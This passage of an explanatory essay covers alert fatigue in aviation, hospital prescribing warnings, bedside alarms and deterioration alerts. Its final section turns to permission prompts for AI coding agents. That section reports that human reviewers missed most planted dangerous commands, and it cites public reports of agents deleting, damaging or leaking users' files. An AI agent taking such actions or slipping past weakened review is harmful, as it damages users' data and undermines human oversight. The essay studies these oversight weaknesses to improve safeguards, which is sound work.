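Among expert chess players, attention signals delivered a little over 70% of the benefit of being told the move, and weaker players benefited less, so the results do not show that attention signals are better overall. Knowing that a position contains something important helps only players who can find it. The signals were also highly accurate, so the players had no reason to develop a cry-wolf response. With less accurate software, a false "look here" would waste some thinking time, whereas a false "do this" could lead directly to a bad move, a risk that experiments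 on wrong AI advice examine in detail. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, compares automation to trees, which do more damage when they fall if they are taller.

Aviation uses both kinds of alert, depending largely on how much time is available. Controllers get conflict alerts while there is still time to choose between turning an aircraft and changing its height. If the danger persists, a separate cockpit system, TCAS, issues a spoken instruction to climb or descend. When both aircraft have TCAS, their instructions are coordinated so that they move apart. The pilots have only seconds to respond and often cannot see the other aircraft, so an alert that only directed their attention to the danger would be of little use.

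An instruction of this kind works only if everybody knows it takes priority. On 1 July 2002, two aircraft approached each other at the same height over Überlingen in southern Germany. The controller, who could not see the TCAS instructions, told the crew of a Russian airliner to descend, but TCAS was instructing them to climb. They followed the controller, while the crew of the other aircraft, a cargo jet, followed their own TCAS instruction to descend. The aircraft collided and all 71 people on board died. International rules now explicitly require pilots to follow TCAS even when a controller tells them to do the opposite.

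## Hospital alerts: prescribing warnings and patient monitors

When hospitals change an alert, researchers can compare patient outcomes, and the results vary widely. Doctors dismiss most prescribing warnings, and nurses hear many more monitor alarms than they need, but some alerts about deteriorating patients have probably saved lives.

### Why prescribers dismiss warnings

When a doctor orders a drug, software checks the order against the patient's record and may warn about an allergy, an unusual dose or an interaction with another drug. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier research in which prescribers overrode (dismissed) between 49% and 96% of warnings. For allergy warnings alone, most of the override rates collected in *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* (Légat, Van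 Laere and colleagues, 2018) are between 80% and just over 90%. In the largest sample, from a hospital and 36 primary care practices, prescribers overrode 81% of 158,023 warnings in three years.

People usually blame ignored alerts on alert fatigue, a term that covers at least two mechanisms. In overload, a doctor receives more information than there is time or attention to sort, and misses useful warnings among useless ones. In desensitisation, an alert loses its effect as it becomes familiar, however few other alerts there are. A clinic can reduce overload by removing uninformative alerts or reducing doctors' workload, while desensitisation would call for retiring old alerts or changing how they look.

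Ancker and colleagues tested both explanations on the records of 112 primary care clinicians at a network of clinics in and around New York. The records covered about 431,000 visits from January 2010 to June 2013. The clinicians were 93 doctors and 19 nurse practitioners, who are nurses with advanced training who can prescribe. They received about 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies, and 1.27 million reminders. A reminder usually appeared when the clinician opened a patient's record, and recommended care such as a vaccine, a cancer screening or a diabetes test.

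If desensitisation was the cause, clinicians should have accepted a new reminder less often after its first months. If overload was the cause, they should have accepted fewer alerts when they saw more patients, had sicker patients, received more alerts per visit or received more repeats. A repeat was the same alert sent again to the same clinician about the same patient within a year. The researchers used repeats as a stand-in for uninformative alerts because there were more than a million alerts, too many to review by hand. About a quarter of the reminders and a third of the drug warnings were repeats.

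The data mostly supported the overload explanation. The typical clinician accepted 19% of reminders. Acceptance was 30% less likely with each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely with each rise of five percentage points in the share of repeats. The number of patients and visits made no detectable difference, so the problem seems to have been excess reminders within a visit rather than a heavy caseload over the year. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one of six new reminders, which recommended flu vaccination for patients over 65. It probably fell because patients who came in later had already been vaccinated elsewhere.

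A 30% drop in acceptance per reminder is large enough that adding reminders can reduce the total number clinicians accept. Clinicians who receive three reminders per visit accept about 20% of them.

| Reminders per visit | Share accepted | Accepted per 100 visits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 41 |
| 2 | 29% | 57 |
| 3 | 20% | 60 |
| 4 | 14% | 56 |
| 5 | 10% | 49 |
| 6 | 7% | 41 |

Adding a fourth reminder to every visit would reduce accepted reminders from 60 to 56, and with six reminders per visit, clinicians would accept no more than with one. These estimates hold only if the difference between clinicians reflects the effect of adding reminders to one clinician's screen, which an observational study cannot establish. The additional reminders may also be the least useful, in which case clinicians lose little by skipping them.

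Drug warnings were a weaker test because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them, so the rate could hardly fall further. Nurse practitioners accepted about 0.9% and doctors 0.2%. Ancker and colleagues suggest that nurse practitioners may follow guidelines more closely, or defer to the software because they have less training in pharmacology.

Clinicians who overrode the first drug warning about a patient overrode 99.9% of the repeats. For reminders the figure was 88%, so about one repeat in eight succeeded after an initial refusal. That makes sense, since a doctor who has no time to discuss a vaccine in March may have time in June. A clinic could therefore suppress repeated drug warnings with little effect on prescribing, but might want to keep some repeated reminders.

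Six new reminders are too few to rule out desensitisation, and other studies show responses falling over time. In one that Ancker and colleagues cite, doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* (Cha, Jung and colleagues, 2020) followed 993 doctors at a large hospital in Seoul, where warnings appear beneath the order without blocking it. The doctors overrode 62% of 2.7 million alerts. The override rate began to climb after a year, and in the last six months it was about five percentage points higher than in the first twelve months. However, the software was producing more alerts by then, and the doctors who received the most alerts had the largest increases in override rate, so overload could account for much of this rise too.

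### Is dismissing a warning a mistake?

A high override rate does not show that prescribers are making errors. If a patient has taken two drugs together for five years without trouble, the doctor who renews them should dismiss the interaction warning. Légat and colleagues report that prescribers who override allergy warnings often say that the patient has tolerated the drug before, that the benefit outweighs the risk or that the allergy only needs monitoring.

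The allergy lists behind these warnings are also unreliable. They mix true allergies with ordinary side effects, and software often extends an allergy to a whole class of related drugs. Légat and colleagues describe a study of patients whose records listed a penicillin allergy, although a skin test had come back negative. Of the 55 who returned to the hospital within a year, 20 had the allergy listed in their records again without a proper reason.

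Finding out how many overrides are mistakes requires reading patients' charts. In *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients*, Nanji and colleagues (2014) did this for a sample of overrides and judged 53% of them appropriate. The share was 92% for allergy warnings but only 12% for recommendations to adjust a drug for poor kidney function. A single override rate for the whole system would hide this difference.

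Wong and colleagues (2018) made a similar assessment of 2,448 overrides in *Prospective Evaluation of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Over-rides in the Intensive Care Unit* and judged 82% appropriate. Actual or potential harm from the drug followed 2.7% of the appropriate overrides and 16.5% of the inappropriate ones. Per 1,000 overrides, that is about 22 cases among the 816 appropriate ones and 30 among the 184 inappropriate ones, so the inappropriate minority accounted for more than half of the actual or potential harm.

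The objection that doctors are right to dismiss useless warnings is therefore mostly correct, but those warnings still take time and, if Ancker and colleagues are right about overload, make it harder to spot the warning about kidney function. How much harm this does is uncertain. Légat and colleagues found only one study of what happened to patients after prescribers overrode allergy warnings, and it reported few adverse events.

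Hospitals that try to fix the problem often measure success by the override rate, which can mislead. Ancker and colleagues note that when a children's hospital removed irrelevant interaction warnings, its pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86%. Acceptance doubled from 7% to 14%, but this doesn't show that pharmacists paid more attention. Acceptance would also double if a hospital deleted half of its warnings, all of them ones that pharmacists always dismissed, and nobody read the rest any more carefully. The change would still save time, but to learn whether it improved control, the hospital would have to count how many dangerous orders got through before and after.

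Narrowing the rules cuts warnings more safely than turning off a whole category. Prescribers accept an allergy warning more readily when the patient is allergic to the exact drug and not just to its class. Software can also check whether the patient has taken the drug safely before, and ignore allergies to inactive ingredients that don't matter. These changes need accurate records, so reducing alert fatigue also involves correcting allergy lists.

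### Changing a monitor's threshold

A bedside monitor raises an alarm when a measurement such as heart rate or blood oxygen crosses a limit. Checking the alarm can take longer than dismissing a warning on a screen, because a nurse may have to leave one patient to look at another.

Blood-oxygen monitors at UCSF Health, a hospital system in San Francisco, produced an average of 58 low-oxygen alarms per patient per day. A nurse with four such patients would hear one about every six minutes, more often than the one every ten minutes that industrial guidance considers acceptable for a plant operator. Wendy Horton, a UCSF Health executive, described in Becker's Hospital Review how a team of clinicians questioned the alarm limit. The monitors sounded when oxygen saturation, the share of the blood's haemoglobin that carries oxygen, fell below 92%. In 70% of these alarms, saturation never fell below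 88%, and half of the alarms resolved within 30 seconds.

The team lowered the limit to 88% in a pilot on two units. Alarms fell by about 70%, and the estimated average delay in detection was 11 seconds. A nurse busy with another patient often takes longer than that to reach the bedside. The change required no new equipment, but staff had to audit charts and page doctors whose orders still specified the old limit.

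This looks like a good trade, but the 70% reduction follows almost by definition from the new threshold. If 70% of dips stop before 88%, an alarm set at 88% will stay silent for all of them. Whether any of those patients needed help matters more. Someone whose oxygen settles at 89% for two hours never triggers the new alarm, and the 11-second figure doesn't apply to that patient because it covers only dips that reach 88%. Horton's article reports the fall in alarms but no effect on patients, which UCSF was still tracking.

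Hospitals can also keep the old limit and delay the alarm. Brief disturbances, such as a patient moving or a nurse repositioning a sensor, often end before the delayed alarm would sound. In *Improving Alarm Performance in the Medical Intensive Care Unit Using Delays and Clinical Context* (2009), Görges, Markewitz and Westenskow observed an intensive care unit for 200 hours and recorded 1,214 alarms. Staff responded effectively to 23%, ignored 41%, and responded to the remaining 36% without effective action. The researchers calculated that a 14-second delay would have removed half of the ignored or ineffective alarms, and a 19-second delay would have removed two thirds.

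Lowering an alarm's threshold filters out shallow dips in oxygen saturation, while adding a delay filters out short ones. Suppose patients on a ward have 100 dips below 92% in a day, and three of those dips need a nurse. Two of the three fall quickly below 88%, and the third stays around 90% for an hour. Of the 100 dips, 30 go below 88%, 50 last longer than 30 seconds (including all three that need a nurse), and five stay between 88% and 92% for more than five minutes.

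| Alarm rule | Alarms | Real problems flagged, of 3 | Precision | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 92% | 100 | 3 | 3% | None |
| Below 88% | 30 | 2 | 6.7% | Seconds |
| Below 92% for 30 seconds | 50 | 3 | 6% | 30 seconds |
| Below 88%, or below 92% for five minutes | 35 | 3 | 8.6% | Seconds for two, five minutes for one |

Lowering the limit more than doubles precision but misses the slow decline. Waiting 30 seconds catches it but delays the alerts for the two patients who are getting worse fast. The combined rule does best here because it waits only when the measurement is mildly abnormal. It would do worse on a ward where mild dips turn dangerous within five minutes, and it is harder for staff to remember.

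The simple change to 88% would flag two of this ward's problems instead of three, so the nurses would have to respond in time to 1.5 times as large a share of the alarms to catch as many problems as before. If they reached 60% of the old alarms in time, they would have to reach 90% of the new ones. If they already reached 80%, even reaching every new alarm in time would not make up for the lost event. Cutting alarms is therefore most valuable where people have already stopped responding, and a hospital should measure their response before it changes the limit. Fewer alarms can still be worthwhile for other reasons, such as letting patients sleep.

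### High scores and a rapid response team

Fewer alarms and overrides are useful only if patients do better. The largest recent claim of better patient outcomes comes from RWJBarnabas Health, a New Jersey hospital system that used a risk score from Epic, a medical records software company. The score combines 31 items, including vital signs, laboratory results and nursing assessments. Pennic (2026) reports in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* that the software recalculates the score every 15 minutes and sorts patients into green, yellow and red groups.

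When a patient's score reaches about 60 points, the software marks the patient red and messages the phones of the hospital's rapid response team, critical care staff who go to deteriorating patients on ordinary wards. The alert bypasses the patient's own doctor and bedside nurse. According to Becker's Hospital Review, RWJBarnabas chose this route after a committee studied how often the alerts fired and whether they fired for the right patients, and adjusted the system because it was too sensitive. The software sends no message if the patient is already receiving intensive or comfort care, or has triggered a rapid response or sepsis alert in the past six hours.

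The study, published in *NEJM AI* in 2026, included 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals. The share who died in hospital fell from 23.1% before the system was introduced to 18.6% afterwards. The rapid response team evaluated 37.5% of patients, up from 25.3%, without a surge in transfers to intensive care. After adjustment for differences between the two groups, the odds of dying (deaths divided by survivors) were 18% lower, an odds ratio of 0.82. The unadjusted ratio is about 0.76, so differences between the groups seem to explain part of the raw improvement.

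A before-and-after study cannot separate the effect of the alerts from that of anything else that changed at the same time. Treatments and staffing may have improved. RWJBarnabas was also completing its move to Epic's software when it began validating the score. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* credits training, alerts and team notification together, and the study could not separate their effects.

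Mortality did not change among patients whose scores were just below the threshold, who were nearly as ill but triggered no message to the team. This makes better staffing or a milder winter a less likely explanation for the fall in the death rate among red patients, since either should have helped both groups. It is also some evidence against an effect of record-keeping. Nurses who know about the score may record more observations and so push less sick patients above 60, which would lower the death rate among red patients without saving anybody. But this would probably also have lowered the death rate just below the threshold, by moving the sickest patients out of that group. The comparison does not rule out an improvement that helped only the very sickest patients, such as better intensive care.

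The size of the effect is another reason for caution. For every 1,000 high-risk patients, the team evaluated 122 more than before, and applying the adjusted odds ratio to the original death rate gives about 33 fewer deaths. If the additional evaluations caused the whole improvement, fewer than four were needed to prevent each death, and few medical interventions work that well. The team may also have reached some patients earlier whom it would have seen anyway, which would make the figure more believable. But I would be surprised if the alerts accounted for the whole reduction in deaths.

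*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* studied the same Epic score with a stronger design, called regression discontinuity. It drew on 9,938 patients at one academic hospital in 2021 and 2022, and compared those whose scores were just above the alert threshold with those just below it. These two groups should be almost equally ill, so a sudden difference in their outcomes probably comes from the alert. Patients just above the threshold were 10.4 percentage points less likely to need a rapid response team, go to intensive care or suffer a cardiac arrest.

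That outcome is hard to interpret because two of its three parts are decisions by staff. At RWJBarnabas, more visits by the rapid response team counted as a sign that the system was working, whereas in the other study, fewer calls to such a team counted as the benefit. Either could be right, depending on whether staff acted early enough to avoid an emergency or just called less often. Deaths are easier to interpret, but they are rare enough that a study needs many patients to detect a difference.

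### Randomised trials

A trial that assigns the alert at random removes most of these doubts. The most encouraging one tested CONCERN, an early warning system that Rossetti and colleagues (2025) described in *Nature Medicine*. It analyses nurses' records, including how often they check a patient and what they add in comments. Nurses often notice that something is wrong before the vital signs show it, for instance from a change in the patient's colour or alertness, and they respond by checking more often. The software turns this pattern into a green, yellow or red marker in the patient's record, with no pop-ups and no need to click.

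The researchers assigned 74 hospital units, with about 60,000 admissions, to use CONCERN or continue usual care. NEJM Journal Watch reports that 0.55% of patients in the CONCERN units died in hospital, against 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death per 250 patients. Patients in the CONCERN units also went home sooner. They were about 25% more likely to move to intensive care, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, which suggests that staff responded to the colours by escalating care earlier.

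The trial has weaknesses. Staff knew which system they had, and randomising 74 units protects much less against chance differences than randomising 60,000 patients separately would. A cut in deaths of a third or more is also surprisingly large for a display that people can ignore. Still, the trial is considerably better evidence than a before-and-after comparison, and it shows that an alert can be useful without interrupting anyone.

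Another successful trial, reported in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024), involved 39 doctors and 15,965 patients. Software read each patient's electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and warned the doctor if it predicted a high risk of death. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group had died, compared with 4.3% in the control group. The warning gave doctors information they might not have found by reading the recording themselves.

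Alerts about kidney injury did much worse. Sudden loss of kidney function is common in hospital and often goes unnoticed at first. The usual sign is a rise in creatinine, a waste product in the blood. *Electronic Health Record Alerts for Acute Kidney Injury* (Wilson et al., 2021) randomised 6,030 patients at six hospitals in one American health system. For half of them, a pop-up told the clinician about the injury and offered a standard set of orders. Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients in the alert group had got worse, needed dialysis or died, compared with 20.9% of those without alerts.

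Patients seemed to fare worse with the alert at the two hospitals that did not train doctors, where 15.6% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 8.6% in the other group. These hospitals contributed only 765 patients, and a difference in one subgroup of a trial can easily be chance, even when the statistics look convincing. The alerts changed some aspects of care, but Wilson and colleagues could not trace the deaths to those changes. These results don't establish that kidney alerts kill people, but they are a reason not to assume that an extra alert can do no harm beyond a little annoyance.

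*A Randomized Clinical Trial Assessing the Effect of Automated Medication-Targeted Alerts on Acute Kidney Injury Outcomes* (Wilson et al., 2023) later tested a more specific alert, which named a drug the patient was taking that might be damaging the kidneys. Doctors stopped the drug within a day in 61% of cases with the alert and 56% without it. The share of patients who got worse, needed dialysis or died was 23.1% with the alert and 25.3% without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

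Some favourable studies are weaker evidence than they appear because they compare alerts that clinicians acted on with alerts that they didn't. In *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, software flagged 2,906 of 35,627 patients on ordinary wards. Within a day, clinicians reassessed or treated 48% of the flagged patients. Of these, 1.06% had a cardiac arrest, compared with 2.07% of the other flagged patients. But clinicians chose whom to reassess, and they may have passed over patients they could do little more for. Those patients would have had more cardiac arrests with or without the software. Statistical adjustment can correct for this only as far as the records show why clinicians acted.

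*The Usability of Continuous Monitoring Devices With Deterioration Alerting Systems*, a review of monitors on ordinary wards, found 12 studies that measured mortality. Survival improved in five and did not change significantly in the other seven.

### Why some alerts helped

People who design clinical alerts often recommend that an alert have high precision, call for a clear action and go to someone whose job is to respond. All three recommendations are sensible, but the trials support some more strongly than others.

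| Alert | Who received it | What it asked for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic score at RWJBarnabas | Rapid response team | A visit to the patient | Fewer deaths, before-and-after study |
| CONCERN colours | Ward nurses and doctors | Nothing specific | Fewer deaths, randomised |
| Electrocardiogram warning | The patient's doctor | Attention to a high-risk patient | Fewer deaths, randomised |
| Kidney pop-up | Clinician using the record | Standard kidney orders | No overall benefit, randomised |
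| Kidney alert naming a drug | Clinician using the record | Reconsider the drug | No clear benefit, randomised |

Precision probably matters a great deal for alerts that interrupt people. Before the change at RWJBarnabas, nearly a quarter of the patients flagged red died in hospital, so a team member who answered a red alert had good reason to expect someone seriously ill. By contrast, an oxygen alarm at UCSF usually meant a temporary dip. But precision cannot explain the kidney results. The pop-up was presumably right most of the time, since it relied on a laboratory test that largely defines the condition.

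Recommending a clear action doesn't necessarily make an alert effective. The kidney pop-up came with orders ready to sign and did not improve outcomes, while CONCERN suggested no treatment and did well. *Early, Individualized Recommendations for Hospitalized Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Aklilu et al., 2024) tested more specific advice. A doctor and a pharmacist with kidney expertise reviewed each of about 4,000 patients and, for half of them, sent the treating doctor recommendations written for that patient. Doctors carried out more of the recommended steps for those patients than for the others, but outcomes were no better. Perhaps the available treatments for this kind of kidney injury don't work very well, and good alert design can't make up for that.

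Alerts can help more when treatment works and speed matters, as with antibiotics for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a randomised project with 598 emergency patients in which a sepsis warning also went automatically to a pharmacist, who could start on the antibiotics while the doctor was still busy with the patient. The median time to antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. Over the following four weeks, patients spent a median of 24.1 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5.

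That project and RWJBarnabas both support sending alerts to someone whose job is to respond. Two trials of heart failure alerts support this more tentatively. Doctors often fail to prescribe all the drugs that guidelines recommend for heart failure. In a Yale study of outpatients, reported by Cardiovascular Business, alerts that listed the missing drugs led doctors to add more of them. A similar alert for patients in hospital with acute heart failure had no effect on prescribing, and only one eligible patient in nine left with the full four-drug treatment, according to the American College of Cardiology's *EHR Alerts for Management of Acute HF in Hospitalized Patients* (2023). Adjusting long-term treatment is part of an outpatient doctor's job, whereas a ward doctor is treating the immediate illness and may reasonably leave the rest to the clinic. However, patients in hospital are also less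 stable, which is a medical reason to hold back some of the drugs.

New information may matter at least as much as any of these. CONCERN alerted doctors to a worry that nurses had recorded only indirectly, and the electrocardiogram software detected a risk that most doctors could not see. Both are more like the valve sensor that Three Mile Island lacked than like another alarm on its panel. The kidney pop-up, by contrast, repeated a laboratory result already in the record, and a repeated drug warning presents information that the same doctor has already considered and rejected.

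Alerts can help by drawing attention to old information that nobody is looking at. The American College of Cardiology's *ALERT* (2026) reports a trial at 35 American hospitals in which alerts notified clinicians that a heart scan had shown a seriously diseased valve, and recommended what to do next. More patients received timely evaluation and treatment. The scan results were already on file, but such findings can sit there for months if each doctor assumes that another is following them up. Medtronic, which makes replacement valves, and the health technology company Tempus funded the trial, according to Cardiovascular Business' *AI-powered EHR alerts make a world of difference for cardiologists, heart patients*. Both had an interest in alerts that lead to more valve procedures, though their involvement doesn't invalidate a randomised trial.

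These comparisons are between different diseases, hospitals and kinds of software, so they can only suggest which feature made the difference. A hospital system with many sites could test this directly by randomly choosing which wards send the score to the rapid response team and which send the same score to the bedside nurse. At RWJBarnabas, a committee decided who would receive the score for all of its hospitals at once.

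## Permission prompts for AI coding agents

AI coding agents often need the user's permission before they act. The user gets one request after another, nearly all harmless, and is expected to notice the dangerous one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which people refused about one in seven dangerous commands, while an automated check blocked almost nine in ten of the same commands.

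A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that read and edit files and run commands. The user describes a task, such as fixing a bug, and the model chooses an action. A program called the harness carries out the action and returns the result, and the model chooses the next one. A session can include hundreds of actions. They usually run on the user's machine with the user's privileges, so the agent can delete or send almost anything the user could.

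A permission prompt pauses the agent and shows the user a command to approve or reject, often with an option to allow similar commands from then on. To judge the request properly, the user has to work out what the command will change, whether that change is part of the task, and whether it can be undone, but the prompt usually contains little more than the text of the command.

A harness may ask about every command that could change something, whether or not it looks suspicious, so the precision of these prompts is very low. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of them. The approval rate alone is little evidence of how well users review requests, just as a high override rate is little evidence of how well doctors review alerts. If 99% of requests are harmless, a user who approves only 97% is being too cautious. Researchers have to plant dangerous requests to find out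 whether users catch them.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work with the agent in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew only that they were in a coding study and that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. At some point in each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command did not run even if the tester approved it.

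Testers blocked 143 of 1,053 commands (13.6%). Anthropic's automated check, auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Both blocked 137 commands. The check also blocked 800 that testers had approved, and testers blocked six that the check allowed.

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

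Requiring approval from both the tester and the check would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the check alone. The testers blocked only 5% of the commands that the check missed, compared with 15% of those that it blocked.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results in the announcement that made auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers. It also chose the commands, and an automated check is presumably best at recognising clearly dangerous ones. The published results for this experiment don't include the rate at which the check blocked harmless commands, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a rate of 0.4% in an earlier test on 10,000 real actions by the company's employees, so the 89% is unlikely to have come from indiscriminate blocking.

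The testers had no files of their own at risk and were being paid to get through a coding session, so they may have lacked what Sterz and colleagues call fitting intentions. A developer whose customer database is at stake would probably look harder. But people who know they are being evaluated also tend to take more care than usual. The experiment therefore gives a poor estimate of how many dangerous commands developers catch in their own work. It is better evidence that the automated check beats ordinary clicking on commands like these, because even reviewers who caught three times as many as the testers would have caught only 41%.

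### How much does fatigue explain?

Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session blocked it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. The automated check performed equally well throughout the sessions.

Alert fatigue probably explains some of this, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Anthropic does not explain how it chose where in the sequence to put the command. If it appeared after a set time, for example, testers who clicked through quickly would have answered more prompts by then, so the group that saw it after many prompts would include more careless testers.

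Even if fatigue caused the whole decline, it would account for few of the misses. If every tester had performed like the early ones, they would have blocked about 179 commands instead of 143, which is 36 fewer misses out of 910. The early testers may have already formed a habit of approving requests in their own work, which a fresh session would not erase. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao et al., 2026) surveyed practitioners about permission requests, and a third admitted they had become less careful over time. Almost half said they read requests carefully, which is hard to reconcile with how the testers behaved, though these were different people.

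Turan's simulation shows what would follow if fatigue were the main problem. A guard, which is software that scores the risk of each action, either lets an action run or sends it to a human reviewer. The reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a capacity of C prompts. After that, reliability falls by 0.02 with each prompt until it reaches a floor of 0.2. For the prompt at position ℓ in the queue:

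r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

With C = 25, the reviewer is perfectly reliable for the first 25 prompts. Reliability falls to 0.5 at the 50th prompt and reaches its minimum at the 65th. Turan ran this on 125 actions, 83 of which he had labelled dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. A dangerous action can get through if the guard doesn't send it to the reviewer or if the reviewer is too tired to catch it.

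| Capacity C | Safest share to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if the guard sends everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In this model, extra prompts at the end of the queue cannot do harm, because even an exhausted reviewer catches a fifth of the dangerous actions. Prompts for harmless actions do harm when they come earlier, because they push dangerous actions back to positions where the reviewer is less reliable. With C = 25 and all 125 actions sent for review, the reviewer catches only a fifth of the dangerous actions among the last 61.

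The shape of this result follows from the assumed fatigue, which the tester data partly support. The testers' catch rate fell from 17% to 5%, a loss of about 70%, which is not far from the model's maximum loss of 80%. But the model's starting rate is much too high, because the simulated reviewer catches everything when fresh and the testers caught only about 17%. Even the simulated reviewer's lowest rate is higher than the testers' best.

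If the reviewer in Turan's simulation tires as assumed but catches only 17% of dangerous actions when fresh, every value of r is multiplied by 0.17. With C = 25, the safest share to send is still 64%, but the reviewer catches about 10% of the dangerous actions instead of 58%. If the guard sends everything, the reviewer catches about 7%, so choosing the ideal number of prompts would stop only two or three more dangerous actions in a hundred. Finding out why a fresh reviewer misses most of them would matter far more.

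### Rare targets

One likely reason is that dangerous prompts are rare. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for forbidden objects in mock X-ray images of baggage. When the share of images containing one fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose four-fold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. The volunteers also spent less time searching.

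Later studies found the same effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a baggage-screening game spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

Psychologists disagree about why people miss rare targets. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute most of these misses to drifting attention, based on an experiment with 60 people. In some tasks, people also get used to pressing the key for "nothing there" and press it too soon. This seems close to the situation of a developer who has just approved forty commands in a row.

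The comparison is limited because a screener searches a cluttered image for an object, whereas a permission prompt may contain a single line of text. Testers who saw the dangerous command among their first few prompts also had little chance to learn during the session that such commands were rare. They would have needed to expect this beforehand, which is plausible for people who use software for a living.

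If rarity is the problem, rest breaks won't solve it. Researchers have tried several other remedies in the laboratory, with poor results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to reduce the effect of rarity, including forcing people to respond more slowly. The only one that worked was inserting short bursts of frequent targets and telling people whether they had found them, but it also produced more false alarms. A coding agent could do something similar with occasional fake requests and immediate feedback, but these would add to the prompts that developers already resent. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted test cases worked no better than having two people read each scan.

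### Commands without their effects

A developer who reads every prompt slowly may still not know what a command will do. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of agents that damaged, deleted or leaked files, or had flaws that could allow this. They found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information for a sound decision. Some reports fell into both groups.

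In one example, a user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace one word in one file. The permission prompt showed a dense line of shell script that would check whether the file existed, make the replacement and search the file afterwards. Its only effect was to change one word, which anyone could have checked at a glance. Short commands can be just as opaque. A request to run a project's set-up script looks routine, but approval covers whatever the script contains.

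Public reports overrepresent dramatic failures, so we can't use these counts to estimate how often prompts mislead people. They do suggest that part of the problem is that users lack the information they need to judge a request. This probably explains less of Anthropic's result, since those commands were meant to be clearly dangerous. But a command that seems obviously dangerous to a study's designer may look like any other line of code to someone in the middle of a task.

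Developers seem to review more closely when they can see what has changed. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. It asked about seven types of action, such as running destructive commands or reading sensitive files, and 64% of the developers said they often approved at least one type without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote and 67% among the rest, a difference small enough to be due to chance. So developers who review code carefully do not necessarily review actions carefully.

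Inspecting diffs, which show the lines a change adds or removes, was an exception. Developers who did so were less likely to approve destructive commands and three other types of action without close review. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. Conscientious developers might also tend to do both kinds of checking, but then one would expect careful code reviewers in general to approve actions more carefully, and they didn't. These findings rely on developers' self-reports. Approving a familiar, low-risk action without close review can also be sensible.

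Knowing about the dangers did not seem to make developers more careful. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more requests.

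Zhong and colleagues propose showing users the effects of an agent's commands and dropping most of the prompts. Their system, YoloFS, lets the agent run commands but holds its file changes in a separate area. At the end, the user sees which files the agent has altered and keeps or discards the changes. The agent can also inspect the effects of each command. In 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and in the other three the changes waited for the user's decision. This does not show that users would have rejected them. Undoing changes cannot recover a leaked secret, so YoloFS still asks before the agent opens sensitive files. Among the reports with a clear outcome, 40% involved harm that nobody could fully reverse.

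### Plans, single actions and standing rules

Claude Code can also present a plan for the whole task before it starts work. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of requests for single actions, so the same people evidently don't approve everything the software shows them.

The two figures measure different things. Developers may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, or because reading it made them change their minds, and rejecting a good plan on a whim counts the same as rejecting a dangerous one. A plan also describes the work in terms of the user's goal. The user is the best judge of that goal, but may know less than the agent about what a particular command does. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they intervened, 65% mentioned an agent that had misunderstood the task, and 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command.

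How often faults occur may also matter. If four in ten plans need changing, developers expect faults and look for them. Plans take longer to read than commands, but there are far fewer of them. Approving plans therefore seems a better use of a developer's attention than approving individual commands, provided that another safeguard covers cases where the agent departs from the plan or carries out a sound plan with a destructive command.

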